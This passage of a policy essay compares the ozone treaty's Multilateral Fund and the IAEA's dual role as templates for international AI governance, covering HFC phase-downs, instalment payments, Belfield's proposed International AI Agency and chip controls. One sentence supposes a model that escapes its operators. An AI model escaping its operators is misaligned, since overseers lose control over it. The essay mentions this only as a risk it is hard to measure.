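| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million |

Countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol covers, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is recovering. IGSD (2023), an environmental policy institute in Washington, credits much of this success to the protocol's Multilateral Fund.

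Many factories switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs too, again with later deadlines for developing countries. Some enterprises that switched to HFCs under the original treaty can now get money from the Fund for a second conversion. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

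### Why the Fund pays in instalments

The Fund pays in instalments so that a country can afford to begin but can't take all the money and then ignore the limits. Under agreements lasting several years, a country accepts a falling limit on its use of a chemical and receives the next instalment after showing that it has stayed within the limit. The Fund can reduce the payment for every kilogram over the limit. Factories that convert must also destroy or disable their old equipment so they can't switch back.

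The treaty also constrains the donors. It recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on adequate money and technology, and a country that isn't getting them can ask the other parties to act before they start proceedings against it. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and neither group can approve spending over the other's opposition.

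The same approach worked outside the Fund. Russia, which didn't qualify as a developing country, admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. Other parties tied international aid to Russia's progress, and it closed its CFC plants by the end of 2000.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs made all this much easier. CFC makers could sell the replacements, so some of the largest companies came to support the phase-out. Electronics firms had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and several found they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning, sometimes at a lower cost. Because the added costs were small, donors could afford to cover much of them. The same treaty might have failed if the substitutes had cost ten times as much.

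Compliance was also easy to measure. Governments report how much of each chemical they produce, import and export, and scientists can check the overall result by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for years when they should have been falling. Measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and emissions fell.

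Paying for measured results can still go wrong. HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant, is a very powerful greenhouse gas. Under a separate climate treaty, factories once earned carbon credits for destroying it, and some produced more of the gas so they could be paid to destroy it. The HFC-23 emissions that countries report also continue to differ from the amount scientists observe. The ozone treaty's parties discussed this difference at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali. They encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily, but couldn't agree on terms for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

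New contributions from donors also fell by almost a third at that meeting. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency had recommended a budget close to the previous record of $965 million, KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported. The parties agreed on $695 million, 41% to 57% of the estimated need. The Ozone Secretariat called the support adequate, but many delegates said it didn't match what countries needed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Because developing countries' duties depend partly on the money, a shortfall gives them a reason to delay.

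### What each treaty's aid buys

| | Nuclear | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Does aid depend on meeting the standard? | Loosely. IAEA members can get projects without joining the NPT | Largely. The Fund pays in instalments as countries meet their limits |
| Are the budgets separate? | Formally yes, but negotiators trade increases in one for increases in the other | Aid and compliance share one fund, and the secretariat has its own small budget |
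| Can outsiders measure compliance? | Well for declared material, with difficulty for secret sites | Well, using production and trade data and air samples |

Inspections and development competed at the IAEA even though they had separate budgets, while the ozone treaty did not have the same conflict even though its fund was shared. The likely reason is that, in terms of the multitask model, the ozone negotiators found a kind of aid that made safety easier. A new refrigerator production line serves both development and ozone protection. A radiotherapy machine may save many lives, but it does not help an inspector find missing uranium, so every euro spent on the machine is unavailable for inspections.

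Development aid therefore extended the reach of safety standards most clearly where it paid for compliance itself. The nuclear treaty provides weaker evidence of this effect, and some evidence that unrelated aid competes with safety for the same budget. Neither history shows that governments lowered the standard itself to make room for aid, although both treaties gave poorer countries easier terms, such as later deadlines or lower fees.

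### Borrowing the designs for AI

The nuclear model has attracted more interest from people who design AI institutions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with both of the IAEA's tasks. It would set safety standards for frontier models and monitor compliance, and it would help countries get access to AI through skills and computing power. A supporting Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that meet the standards import the most advanced chips.

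This condition would make Belfield's agency stricter than the IAEA, whose development projects don't depend on NPT membership. The condition is closer to the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. But the agency could repeat the nuclear budget dispute, because cheap computing power for students doesn't help anyone test a frontier model. Its members would have to decide each year how much to spend on computing access and how much on testing.

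Critics object that nuclear material is physical and AI is software, which people can copy and send anywhere. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but argues that training one still requires huge data centres, which inspectors could monitor. He expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers. He concedes that his argument would be much weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with less computing power or to spread the work across many sites.

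His reply applies better to the making of models than to their spread. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but not the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Copying a model, unlike producing more of a banned chemical, doesn't require a factory. Hardware controls would therefore have to work before a developer releases a model.

Another objection is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield answers that testing will produce the evidence, and notes that the IAEA's first safeguards in the late 1950s and early 1960s covered only research reactors and small power reactors. AI rules could likewise expand as knowledge grows. The ozone negotiators could set a limit in tonnes, but no comparable unit exists for the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen or escapes its operators, so an AI fund couldn't pay a country for each unit of risk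 it removes.

An AI fund could pay for work that outsiders can check. In a hypothetical scheme, the fund gives a country $1 million a year for an incident response team and a small testing laboratory. Before each payment, visiting specialists send the team a simulated emergency and ask the laboratory to repeat a published test. If the team doesn't respond or the laboratory can't reproduce the result, the fund pays for more training and withholds the rest of the money. These checks would measure competence, which is only a proxy for safety, but their results would be harder to fake than a strategy document. The proposed UN fund for AI capacity-building could work this way if its members reserved some money for testing and incident response. If it paid mainly for chips and general skills, it would be more like the IAEA's technical cooperation.

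AI also lacks the cheap substitutes that helped the ozone treaty. A refrigerator with a different chemical keeps food just as cold, but a developer that gives up its most capable model may have nothing equivalent to sell. The comparison with ozone works better for safeguards that cost little and leave the product mostly unchanged, such as a secure test environment or a filter against requests for weapons.

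The main weakness of both comparisons is that most developing countries have less bargaining power over AI. Rich countries paid for China and India to switch from CFCs because those two could have undone the ozone treaty by making more of them. Most developing countries have no frontier AI company to restrain, so their refusal to sign would threaten a safety agreement much less. They could still refuse to host developers that want to avoid the rules, or to buy models that fail agreed tests. Without such a joint threat, they have less to offer in return for aid than China and India had in 1990.
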